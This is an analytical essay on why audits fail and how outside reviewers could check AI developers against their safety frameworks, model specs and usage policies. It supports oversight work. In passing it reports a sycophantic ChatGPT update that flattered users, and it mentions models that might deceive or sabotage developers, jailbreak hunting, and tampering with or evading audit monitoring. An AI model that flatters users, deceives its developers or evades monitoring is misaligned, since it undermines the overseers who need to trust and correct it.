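The way auditors are paid is the best-documented cause of bad audits. The remedy is for someone other than the audited company to choose the auditor and set a fee that covers the work. A regulator could still charge the company for this through a central fund. In Gujarat the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of perhaps $7,300, though Duflo and colleagues call these figures far from definitive. The evidence supports changing who chooses the auditor, who pays and who checks the audits all at the same time, and changing only who pays might achieve little.

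Auditors who want repeat business face a similar temptation. Dyck and colleagues found that half of the auditors who exposed a fraud lost the client that year or soon after, compared with about 15% when someone else exposed the fraud. Some of those who exposed a fraud may have resigned, but the figure would still worry a partner whose income depends on one large account.

The usual remedy is to make companies change auditors every few years, but Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent false reports, presumably because auditors still wanted to attract other clients. The supply-chain study gives more support to changing the individual auditors. They all worked for the same firm, so a new team could find more violations without the factory switching firms. A technology company's auditor could easily rotate its staff this way, as long as enough people on the team still understand the company's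 systems.

An audit can also have too narrow a scope. Dyck and colleagues quote the head of a large accounting firm as saying that an audit attests to the accounts "based on information that the company itself provides". Facebook's first privacy assessor took much the same approach. The remedy is to make the auditor responsible for looking for the problem. In October 2002 a new American standard gave auditors more responsibility for detecting fraud, and the share of exposed frauds that auditors brought to light rose from 6% before the Enron and WorldCom scandals to 24% afterwards. The new standard can't explain the whole rise, because the scandals had also given every auditor a reason to be more careful.

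Missing documents are harder to deal with because an auditor may not know they exist. Access helps. In the American fraud data, inside information raised the chance that someone would expose a fraud by 15 percentage points, although the effect disappeared when larger cases were given more weight. The best remedy is still to check the company's list against independent records, but neither the Gujarat experiment nor the supply-chain study tested this. The regulator should also ask questions when a whole report is missing. About 30% of the plants in Gujarat submitted no audit in a given year, and under the old system the most polluting plants seem to have been the most likely not to submit one.

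Advance notice gives a company time to tidy up. Factories may get several weeks' warning of an announced audit, and a plant in Gujarat could run its pollution filters on the day the auditor came. Some of the "false" readings there may have been accurate when the auditor took them. But auditors gave notice under both systems, and their reports became much more accurate under the new one, so tidying up can't explain most of the problem. Because the auditors always gave notice, the experiment also doesn't show how much more accurate their reports would have been if they themselves had made surprise visits.

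An auditor of internal rules can avoid the problem by including older cases, because a manager can quickly rewrite a manual but would find it much harder to change the decisions that moderators made under the old one.

Staff have good reason to fear speaking up. Of the employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 82% said they had lost their jobs, left under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Among all employee whistleblowers, 45% stayed anonymous. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the legal protection Congress added for whistleblowers in 2002 had any effect.

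Paying people to report wrongdoing seems to work better. Under American law, people who report fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, and only 14% in other industries. The difference remained after adjusting for other features of the industries, though this wasn't an experiment. Similar rewards would be difficult to offer for reporting most broken ethical promises, because there is usually no recovered money to share. An auditor can at least take anonymous reports and interview staff without telling their managers who said what.

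An auditor who finds a gap may have no right to publish it. The remedy is a contract that lets the auditor publish the findings, or a law that requires the auditor to send them directly to a regulator, though the evidence for this is thin. Under the old system, Gujarat's auditors lied in their reports to the regulator, so a right to report isn't enough when the client controls the auditor's income. But once the reports became accurate, the plants most likely to face severe penalties cut their pollution the most. This suggests that findings should at least reach somebody who can punish the company, even if the public never sees them.

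### When an audit gives false comfort

A bad audit can be worse than none if people trust it and stop looking for themselves. The best-known example is the Ali Enterprises factory in Karachi, which made jeans for the German retailer KiK. According to Social Accountability International's *Q & A*, the Italian firm RINA certified the factory on August 20, 2012 under SA8000, a labour standard the organization owns. The certificate meant that the factory had met standards in nine areas, including health and safety (Walsh and Greenhouse, 2012, *Inspectors Certified Pakistani Factory as Safe Before Disaster*).

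The fire on September 11 killed more than 250 people, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits and barred windows. A court in Karachi later convicted two men of arson, but the arson doesn't explain why the exits were locked.

RINA (2018) maintained that the factory had complied with the standard when it was audited, about two months before the fire, and that conditions must have changed afterwards. This could be true of the exits, since a manager can unlock a door for an inspector and lock it again the next day, but it is a less convincing defence of the rest of the audit. Clean Clothes Campaign, a labour-rights group, argued that RINA should have detected serious safety problems in the building, including accumulated flammable material. The group's *Factory certification body fails to assist victims of Karachi factory fire* (2012) adds that the factory wasn't legally registered, which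 an auditor could have checked without visiting the site.

Several causes of audit failure may have combined here. The organisation behind the standard got much of its funding from corporations and relied on 21 affiliates around the world, according to Pakistan Today's *Inspectors certified factory as safe before disaster*. RINA also used a subcontractor, and in 2018 campaigners filed a complaint with Italy's OECD contact point accusing both of failing to detect abuses. After months of mediation, RINA refused to sign an agreement that would have led to payments to the families and required it to improve its audits, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Faulty Pakistan factory audit*. KiK paid compensation after an international campaign.

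The certificate gave a buyer that might have sent its own inspector less reason to do so, because another firm had already declared the building safe. An article republished in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Pakistan* argues that the certificate removed any incentive for the owners or KiK to make the factory safer. That probably goes too far, because the owners still stood to lose their factory in a fire.

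Gujarat's old system created less false comfort, even though so many of its reports were false. The regulator didn't believe them and gave them only a cursory review, so the audits mostly wasted money. Readers take false comfort only from reports they trust, so a well-known auditor could be more dangerous than an obscure one. They also take more comfort when they think the audit covered more than it did, as they easily could with Facebook's first privacy assessments.

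An auditor can reduce this danger by stating on the first page what the audit did not examine, and by putting an expiry date on the opinion. Companies should also lose the right to advertise the result if they change the rules the auditor tested. The auditor's liability matters too. RINA could refuse to sign the mediation agreement because the OECD process was voluntary. A firm that expected to compensate people harmed by a careless certificate would have a strong reason to test the emergency exits.

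## What have AI developers promised, and which internal documents correspond to those promises?

AI developers make most of their promises in safety frameworks, documents on how models should behave, and usage policies for customers. An auditor usually has to work from these promises, which the developer wrote, interprets and can rewrite, whereas the inspectors who certified the Karachi factory used a standard written by an outside organisation.

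### What the safety frameworks promise

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the French non-profit SaferAI, assessed the twelve frameworks that existed. Six more companies had made the promise but had not published a framework.

The frameworks generally call for stronger safeguards as a model approaches a dangerous capability, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. The table uses the July 2026 version of Anthropic's framework and the 2025 versions of the other four.

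| Company and framework | Where the company draws a line | What it promises to do there |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Four thresholds, including AI that could replace its own researchers | Publish its reasoning in regular Risk Reports; delay development only in certain cases that depend on competitors |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | "High" and "Critical" levels of capability, tied to harms such as thousands of deaths | Add safeguards at High and halt further development at Critical |
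| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | "Critical Capability Levels" for weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation and AI research | Match security to the level; choose other measures case by case |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | A model that would "uniquely enable" a listed catastrophe | Stop development if it can't reduce the risk enough |
| xAI, Risk Management Framework | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks | It "may" temporarily shut down the system |

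Meta's word "uniquely" means that a dangerous model doesn't cross the company's risk threshold if a competitor's model is equally dangerous. Google DeepMind also compares its models with those already widely available. Stelling and colleagues warn that this could lead all companies to lower their standards, although a company with fixed limits might fall behind a less careful one. An auditor would need to know what competitors' models can do before deciding whether Meta had broken its promise.

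The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 separates what the company will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which contains goals rather than firm commitments, and a Risk Report every three to six months. It addresses legal requirements in separate documents, including the Frontier Compliance Framework of December 2025. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger thezvi, Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, objects that the compliance framework is weaker than the policy and has no binding provisions on models that Anthropic uses only internally. An auditor would first have to settle which of these two documents the company's promise refers to.

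### The internal counterparts

Each promise should correspond to something that staff use or produce. The documents vary between companies, but an auditor could start with a list like this one.

| Public promise | Internal counterpart | Question for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | Test protocols, raw results and the date of each run | Did staff test the version they released? |
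| Weigh the risks before release | Release memos, objections from staff, board papers | Did executives sign the memo before the launch? |
| Protect the model from thieves | Access lists, security settings and logs | Who could have copied the model last month? |
| Make the model behave as described | Instructions to human raters and automated graders, system prompts | Do graders reward answers that the public document rules out? |
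| Enforce the usage policy | Enforcement manuals and software thresholds | How sure must the software be before it blocks a user? |
| Respond to dangerous incidents | Incident procedures and logs | Did staff follow the procedure last time? |

Some frameworks name the internal documents that correspond to their promises. OpenAI's staff compile a Capabilities Report and a Safeguards Report for an internal Safety Advisory Group, which makes recommendations to the company's leaders. The leaders can decide without the group, so an auditor should compare the dates of the group's recommendations with those of the leaders' decisions.

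Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has sections on the review a model goes through before staff may use it, the monitoring of internal use, and sandboxing (running a model in an isolated environment). The company also promises to keep its practices in line with its Risk Reports, or to track and report noteworthy changes. Each report therefore gives an auditor new criteria. If Anthropic described a monitoring system in August, the auditor can check whether it was still running in October.

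Incident procedures are harder to find. In the May 2025 edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised to develop internal safety procedures for incidents. The July 2026 edition has no such clause. Anthropic may have moved the subject to another document, and it may well have better procedures than before, but an auditor who used only the current policy would have no reason to ask for them.

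### Documents on model behaviour

OpenAI published the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024. It describes how the company wants its models to respond and ranks the instructions they receive. OpenAI's rules override those of a business using the model, which usually override the user's. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The company wrote it mainly for Claude to learn from and uses it to produce and grade training material.

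Anthropic also writes more specific guidelines for Claude, not all of which are public. In the constitution, the company says it aims to make all its guidelines, training targets and rewards consistent with that document, which prevails in a conflict. This commitment resembles Principle 16(e) of the UN Guiding Principles. An auditor with access to the guidelines could test directly whether they are consistent with the constitution. However, the constitution covers only Claude models for general use, so a specialised model could follow different rules without breaking the promise.

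In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with almost anything, although OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to be sycophantic. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. An auditor comparing the Model Spec with the list of release tests could have noticed the missing test before the launch.

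A company can quickly change a model's behaviour by editing its system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation starts. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation, violating its internal policies and bypassing its code review. It then published Grok's system prompts, which lets outsiders compare them with xAI's public statements, but they still have to trust that the published prompts are the ones in use.

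Usage policies mostly bind customers, so the company's own promise is to enforce them. Anthropic's latest revision, effective November 12, 2026, bans sustained and needless cruelty towards its models. According to Protos' *Anthropic bans users from bullying Claude*, the rule is for extreme cases, and Anthropic will enforce it mainly through Claude's ability to end a conversation. The relevant internal guidance is therefore whatever was used to train Claude on when to end one. If that training also made Claude end conversations with users who were merely frustrated, it would conflict with the policy, which specifically exempts them.

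### What makes a clause auditable?

In October 2024 Anthropic described its central promise as a commitment not to train or deploy models unless it had implemented "adequate safeguards". An auditor can't check whether safeguards are adequate until somebody decides which attackers they must stop and how often they may fail. The current promise to publish a Risk Report every three to six months is much easier to check, since the auditor only needs the publication dates. Anthropic also promises to share the unredacted report with at least 200 employees and to update its board every quarter on reports that staff have broken the policy. An auditor could check the first of these promises against access logs and the second against board papers.

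Anthropic must publish a risk analysis within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed. This deadline is less useful because staff can postpone it by putting off the determination. An auditor would have to read test results and messages to find out when staff had enough evidence to decide.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) gives a good example of an auditable goal. In February, the company set a goal of building an internal method for finding jailbreaks, or ways of getting past a model's safeguards, by January 1, 2027. The method had to match everything that outside participants could find together in its bug bounty, which rewards people for finding such flaws. Anthropic reported that it achieved this on October 6. The goal has a date, a benchmark and a report that an auditor could ask to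 see. The auditor might also ask about scope, because the goal covered chemical and biological weapons, while the announcement describes a comparison with bounties on the biological-weapons safeguards.

A numerical threshold helps an auditor only if people agree on what to measure. Anthropic considers its threshold for automating AI research met if, among other possibilities, AI progress doubles in speed and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. The policy defines doubling as two years of normal progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows 9-fold each year, the doubled rate would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. The definition is clear enough, but the auditor still needs to know the normal rate and how much of the increase came from AI rather than from new staff and chips.

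At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy's unclear clauses and is also responsible for carrying it out. This is practical, but the person whose work the auditor is checking can then decide what the rules meant. The auditor should ask for a dated record of each interpretation and check whether the officer made it before or after the event.

### How the frameworks scored

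In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues published scores for each framework on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave lower marks for wording such as "we may consider". The median overall score was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best provision on every criterion would have scored 54%, which suggests that much of the shortfall comes from lacking provisions that at least one company had already published.

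| Company | Overall | Internal audit | External audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 25% | 75% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 0% | 50% |
| Meta | 21% | 0% | 10% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| xAI | 16% | 10% | 10% |

Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Microsoft scored highest, at 50%, because its ordinary internal audit covers its framework. On external audit, G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 90% for promising yearly audits of whether it follows its framework. SaferAI discloses that it helped G42 write that framework. OpenAI scored 50% for outside checks of its security and safeguards, but it does not promise to let an outsider check whether it follows the framework as a whole.

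All twelve scored zero on promising not to interfere with outside evaluators' reports. Anthropic was scored on its May 2025 policy and would probably do better now, because the current version bars it from restricting what external reviewers of a Risk Report publish, apart from confidential information.

Like Ranking Digital Rights, SaferAI relied on published documents, so a high mark doesn't show that staff follow the framework. Meta finished just ahead of Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ranking, but the website AI Lab Watch, which considers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

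### When the company changes its promise

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause the training of more capable models if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place, though it reserved the right to lower its requirements if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones. Version 3.0 of the policy dropped the unilateral promise to pause. Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

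In the current version, Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. One is when it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and there is clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. The other is when it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make a strong case that they have contained the risk, and Anthropic can't yet match them. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause in other circumstances, but an auditor can't test this because it isn't a promise to pause.

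The change makes an auditor's job much harder. Under the old text, the auditor could have compared the dates of training runs with the state of the safeguards. Now they first have to establish what Anthropic knew about its competitors' unreleased models.

Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy as the result of more than two years' experience with the policy's benefits and shortcomings. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post by an Anthropic insider, says that the company could always revise the policy, although readers easily got the impression that it couldn't. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, concludes that honesty about constraints is better than promises a company won't keep. GovAI also worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Both of GovAI's points seem right,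 and the first is a reason to treat the old promise as weaker evidence of what Anthropic would have done than it appeared to be.

Anthropic's rewritten policy still requires the company to commission a third party, about once a year, to assess whether it followed the policy's main procedural commitments. As in the previous policy, this review covers procedure and not "substantive outcomes", so a reviewer could confirm that a Risk Report appeared on time without considering whether its conclusions were correct.

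Smaller revisions can matter as much. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic changed its next level of security so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders. Eight days later, the company released Claude Opus 4, the first model under that level. It explained that the main danger came from large numbers of users getting past a model's safeguards, not from the few employees who might be able to steal the model. That may be correct, but an auditor who took the criteria from the policy on release day would have applied an easier standard than one who took them from the policy at the start of the month.

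Google DeepMind changed its framework in 2025 without a detailed explanation, according to Stelling and colleagues. The earlier text named three internal councils that would oversee decisions, while the new one refers to an "appropriate governance function". An auditor could have asked those councils for their minutes. The earlier text also gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress as an example of dangerous acceleration in AI research, while the new one mentions only "historical rates". xAI replaced a promise to notify law enforcement immediately with a statement that it "may" do so.

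Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice this year. In July it specified that the threshold isn't met if overall progress is steady or slowing, even if progress would be dramatically slower without AI tools. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company told the US securities regulator on November 10 that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, rather than on what it has seen from current ones.

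The day before, in the safety report for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said that it didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole. But the difference matters because Anthropic must get an external review of any heavily redacted Risk Report that covers a model that crosses the threshold. It isn't clear from the policy whether the same duty applies when the company has met the threshold but none of its current models has.

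The outside evaluator METR had already questioned Anthropic's earlier judgment in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He promised a report on where the company stands against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

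### Known and alleged breaches

Anthropic reported the first set of lapses itself. In October 2024 it reviewed its first year under the policy and found four, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its policy page:

- Staff finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- They replaced the test tasks named in the policy without updating the policy.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, so the results might have understated its abilities.
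- Tests in one area weren't designed to show the safety margin that the policy required.

Anthropic considered the risk minimal in each case. It began tracking the missing techniques, but it also extended the deadline to six months, since rushed tests can be poor, and dropped the fixed safety margin, since nobody could measure it reliably. Still, no outsider had checked the list, and the company loosened two of the four rules after failing to meet them.

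Google faced criticism for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025 without a safety report. In 2023, it had promised the White House that it would publish reports on all significant new public releases. Google said the release was experimental, though within days anybody could use the model for free. It published a short report about three weeks after the launch and a fuller one later. In August, 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them and that outside testers had examined the model.

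Google DeepMind didn't promise in its framework to publish evaluation results, so an auditor who used only that document would have found no breach. The alleged breach concerns promises the company made elsewhere, and it depends on whether an "experimental" model that anyone can use counts as a public release.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the evaluation results that it had said it would share, and published them in August. Stelling and colleagues add that the model's hacking abilities exceeded limits in xAI's draft framework of February, which the final version in August no longer contained. Because the February text was a draft, xAI could argue that it had never promised to respect those limits.

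In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it treated as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI's framework required safeguards against a misaligned model, one that might deceive its developers or sabotage their work, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without them. The group argued that the release broke a California law requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks.

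OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined strong hacking skills with the ability to work independently for long periods, which its indirect tests suggested this one lacked. It told *Fortune* it was confident that it had complied with the law. OpenAI's defence is fairly good if it recorded this narrower reading before it tested the model, but much weaker if staff found the ambiguity only after the model reached "High". Outsiders can't tell which happened, but an auditor could check the drafts of the framework and the release memo.

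In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises from 2023, using only what the companies had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over 50%. For protecting models from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A zero means only that the researchers found no public evidence, as you would expect when a company keeps its security arrangements secret.

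### Testing the models instead

Outsiders can test behaviour documents more directly, because anybody can ask a model questions and compare the answers with the published rules. Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) automated this in *SpecEval*. They split the developers' documents into more than 100 statements, used software to write questions to test each one, and used the developers' models to judge the answers. Across 16 models from six developers, they found gaps in compliance of up to 20%. Using the developer's own model as the judge makes it harder for the company to complain that an outsider misread its rules, but the judge may overlook the same things as the model it is judging.

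In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for weaknesses in model specifications. They wrote more than 300,000 questions that force a choice between two values, such as a business's profits and fairness to its customers, and put them to 12 models. The models' answers diverged significantly on over 70,000 questions. OpenAI's models broke the company's Model Spec far more often on those questions than on the rest. The models that judged compliance also often disagreed, which suggests that some of the rules are too unclear to apply consistently. A company could use questions like these to find the clauses it needs to rewrite before an audit.

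Neither method can reveal what the company told its staff. If a model flatters users, its raters may have followed instructions that rewarded flattery, or they may have penalized flattery and the training didn't work. A model can also give the right answers despite a bad rulebook. Researchers often test a model without the system prompt that ordinary users get, so the behaviour they measure may differ from the product's. Before August 2025, a tester posing as a child could have caught Meta's chatbot flirting, but would probably have reported a fault in the model, because nothing in the conversation would have revealed that Meta's internal standards allowed it.

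## How would an outside review of compliance with an AI safety policy work?

To find out whether an AI developer follows its own safety framework, an outsider has to read internal documents and talk to staff. Anthropic and G42 have promised to commission this kind of check, known as a compliance review. Homewood, Williams and colleagues found no practical guide for companies arranging one, so they wrote *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025). They prefer "review" to "audit" because audits are usually more formal, give more assurance and often test compliance with the law.

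### Six choices

The company has to choose a reviewer. Homewood and colleagues rated six types of firm on five criteria, and none scored high on all five. The Big Four accounting firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) scored low on AI expertise and high on the other four criteria. Evaluation firms such as METR and Apollo Research knew the most about AI models but had never done a compliance review. It makes sense for an accounting firm to lead the review and hire AI specialists, but PwC's three favourable opinions on Facebook show that experience of compliance work isn't enough by itself.

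The company then decides what the reviewer may see. The evidence falls into four groups:

- Structural sources set out how the company means to govern itself. They include organisation charts, board minutes and signed statements from managers.
- Procedural sources include written procedures, internal reports and approval emails.
- Operational sources include staff interviews, message threads and walkthroughs.
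- Technical sources include test results, system logs, monitoring tools and the models themselves.

Structural sources, such as organisation charts, are easy to provide and do little damage if they leak, but they don't show whether staff follow the rules. The other sources give better evidence, but they take more of the company's time and contain more secrets. Staff who know that a reviewer will read their messages may also move sensitive conversations elsewhere.

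A reviewer can judge compliance in three ways. The first is to grade each promise as the company wrote it, which is quick but leaves a lot to interpretation. For example, one email to a friendly professor might satisfy a promise to "solicit internal and external feedback".

The reviewer can instead use a control framework, which turns each promise into specific arrangements, called controls. Homewood and colleagues give the example of keeping a safety case accurate after a model's release. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe. The controls include two named employees who monitor the safety case, a quarterly review of possible threats and a meeting after each release. The reviewer marks each control as present or absent. Controls are much easier to test than the promise itself, but the company, or a firm it hires, writes them before the review. Facebook's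 managers had a similar advantage when they wrote the assertions that PwC tested. The reviewer could also mark every control as present even if the two employees never opened the safety case.

The third method is to rate how well developed each process is, from 1 (improvised) to 5 (as good as it can be). The usual target is a 3. Homewood and colleagues think this probably goes beyond what a compliance review needs.

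The company then decides how much to disclose. It can keep the review secret, announce only that it happened, or publish a summary or a detailed report. It can also tell governments and large customers more than it tells the public. Similarly, the results of the nuclear power industry's peer reviews are confidential, but a plant may say that it had one.

The company should also decide beforehand whether it will delay a release if the reviewer finds that it has broken its framework. It could wait until it has fixed every failure, wait until it has fixed the most important ones, or release anyway. Homewood and colleagues allow the company to ignore findings it disagrees with, which is a large loophole.

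A company that chooses when to commission a review can wait until it expects a good result. Yearly reviews prevent this but may encourage staff to behave well only when the reviewer is due. That effect would be useful if reviews came before each major release, when careful behaviour matters most. Companies would probably resist this because it could delay their products.

Homewood and colleagues suggest three options for each choice.

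| Choice | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big Four firm | Big Four firm with an evaluation firm | Big Four firm with experts in several fields |
| Evidence | Structural | Structural and procedural, plus staff interviews | All four groups |
| Method | Grade the framework as written | Simple control framework | Detailed control framework |
| Disclosure | Announce that a review happened | Publish the overall result; give a summary privately to governments, industry bodies and large customers | Publish the summary; give them detailed results privately |
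| Response to failures | No delays | Delay some actions until a few key areas comply | Delay some actions until a wider set of key areas complies |
| Timing | When the company chooses | Every 12 months | Every 12 months |

They think leading developers could achieve the first two columns in their first review. A company can mix the columns, although some combinations make little sense. For example, an evaluation firm can't contribute much if it sees only board minutes.

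A company that took every minimalist option would pay an accounting firm to compare its framework with some organisation charts, announce that a review had taken place, and change nothing. That might be useful practice for a first attempt, but the announcement would tell the public almost nothing and might well mislead them. A review would need at least the options in the middle column to be able to find a gap between the framework and what staff do.

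### The four AI Assurance Levels

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes broader "frontier AI audits", in which outsiders with deep and secure access to confidential information verify a developer's claims about safety and security. They also evaluate the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards, including its own policies, the law and industry best practices. "Frontier" covers general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best. Several of the paper's authors work at organisations that might carry out these audits, such as METR and Apollo Research, so they have some stake in the proposal.

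Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, because a correct finding about one product can give a false impression of the rest. A developer's public chatbot may have excellent safeguards while its staff use a more powerful version with fewer. The company may relax a filter the week after the auditor tests it. Even if the product is secure, the computers that store the model may not be, and a thief could then steal the model and run it without any safeguards.

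The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence a reader should have in the auditor's conclusions.

| Level | Length | What auditors can use | What they could find | What they would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Versions of one system, with safety filters on or off; some documents; managers' statements | Dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice |
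| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Deeper access to several systems; samples of logs; decision records; past incidents; interviews across departments | Careless work; selective reporting of test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not examined; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, process and decision; training data; safety-related messages as staff write them | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
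| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; hardware checks; short-notice inspections by several independent teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They suggest this group could include, for example, any company that had in the past year built a system less than three months behind the best. They thought AAL-2 would be feasible by mid-2026, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 possibly during 2027 if investment began soon.

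AAL-2 is the important level for comparing a company's promises with its practice. At AAL-1 the auditors mostly take the company's word for what happens inside it, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that this wouldn't count as an audit in some other fields. At AAL-2 the auditors repeat some of the company's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. They also read release checklists and records of staff raising concerns, and ask people how they really make decisions. They could then say whether staff followed the release procedure for a particular model.

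AAL-4 is meant for cases where nobody trusts the company, or its government, at all. Brundage and colleagues suggest that the US and China might need it to verify an agreement on basic AI safety standards. Most companies that fall short of their frameworks are probably disorganised or rushed, and a moderately thorough auditor could catch many of their failures.

### The industry's narrower account

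The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading AI developers, described in August 2025 how its members use outside assessors. It divides the work into three types:

1. Confirmation checks the developer's own work. An assessor may rerun tests, examine whether they measure the right thing, or review the whole argument that leads from the results to a decision. For example, a test meant to detect an ability to make biological weapons may only measure general knowledge of microbiology.
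2. Robustness applies a different method to the same safety claim. Assessors may design their own tests or try to get past the model's safeguards, as an attacker would.
3. Supplementation adds expertise or staff that the developer lacks, such as a biologist who helps to design a test.

These activities are worthwhile, and an assessor who reruns a test may well find a mistake that nobody would notice in the paperwork. But the Frontier Model Forum focuses mainly on whether models and their safeguards are safe, and it explicitly excludes broader AI auditing and compliance with regulations. Its account starts from the needs of developers, who decide when to bring in an assessor and how much to show them. For security, it also recommends giving assessors "only the minimum information necessary", since they can't lose model weights they never see. Brundage and colleagues instead want access deep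 enough to convince a sceptic.

Confirmation comes closest to a compliance review, because an assessor may check whether the company's tests met its internal requirements. But even the widest form of confirmation relies mainly on documents, which the Forum admits show how a system is supposed to work rather than how it works in practice. An assessor could complete this kind of review without discovering that executives had approved a release before reading the safety memo. Supplementation isn't an independent check, because the outsider is helping with the company's own work.

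### Testing one clause

Anthropic uses classifiers, a type of software filter, to stop people from getting Claude's help with chemical and biological weapons. It exempts some trusted users from the filters. A vaccine laboratory, for example, might have good reason to ask questions that a filter would block. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), Anthropic says it will maintain or improve a set of protections that includes "access controls for trusted users with exemptions to classifier guards". The following example uses invented figures to show how a reviewer could test this clause.

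1. Criterion: no account has an exemption unless an authorised employee approved it in writing beforehand, under the company's own rule on who qualifies.
2. Documents: the rule, the names of employees who may approve exemptions, the application files, the classifiers' current settings and a log of every change to them.
3. Sample: the settings list 400 exempt accounts. The reviewer matches all 400 against the written approvals by computer, then reads 211 files chosen at random to judge whether those customers really qualified.
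4. Interviews: the reviewer asks an engineer, an employee who approves applications and a salesperson what happens when a big customer wants an exemption by Friday.
5. Signs of a gap: an exemption that began before its approval, or one with no approval at all.
6. Finding: "On September 30, nine of the 400 exempt accounts had no written approval. Engineers had exempted them at the request of sales staff, contrary to the company's rule. The company did not meet the criterion. The reviewer did not test how well the classifiers work."

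The reviewer starts from the settings because an exemption that nobody approved won't appear in a list of approvals. The number of files follows from how small a problem the reviewer wants to catch. Suppose four of the 400 customers had approval but didn't qualify. After reading 211 files, the reviewer has 189 left, and the chance that all four unsuitable customers are among them is:

(189/400) × (188/399) × (187/398) × (186/397) ≈ 0.049

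The reviewer therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one. The sample of 211 files is smaller than the 299 cases needed for the police demands discussed earlier because it covers more than half of the total.

The clause doesn't specify who may approve an exemption, so the criterion depends on the company's internal rule. If that rule let any salesperson approve one, the company could easily pass the review. The reviewer should describe the rule in the report and say whether it amounts to a control. The policy also lets Anthropic replace its protections with others that are at least as robust, provided it publishes updates in its Risk Reports. If the access controls had changed, the reviewer would have to look for the update and compare the new controls with the old ones.

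### "A strong argument"

The same method is hard to apply to other parts of the policy. For example, Anthropic recommends that developers whose AI systems have a lot of access and independence should "make a strong argument" that those systems won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself but doesn't guarantee it.

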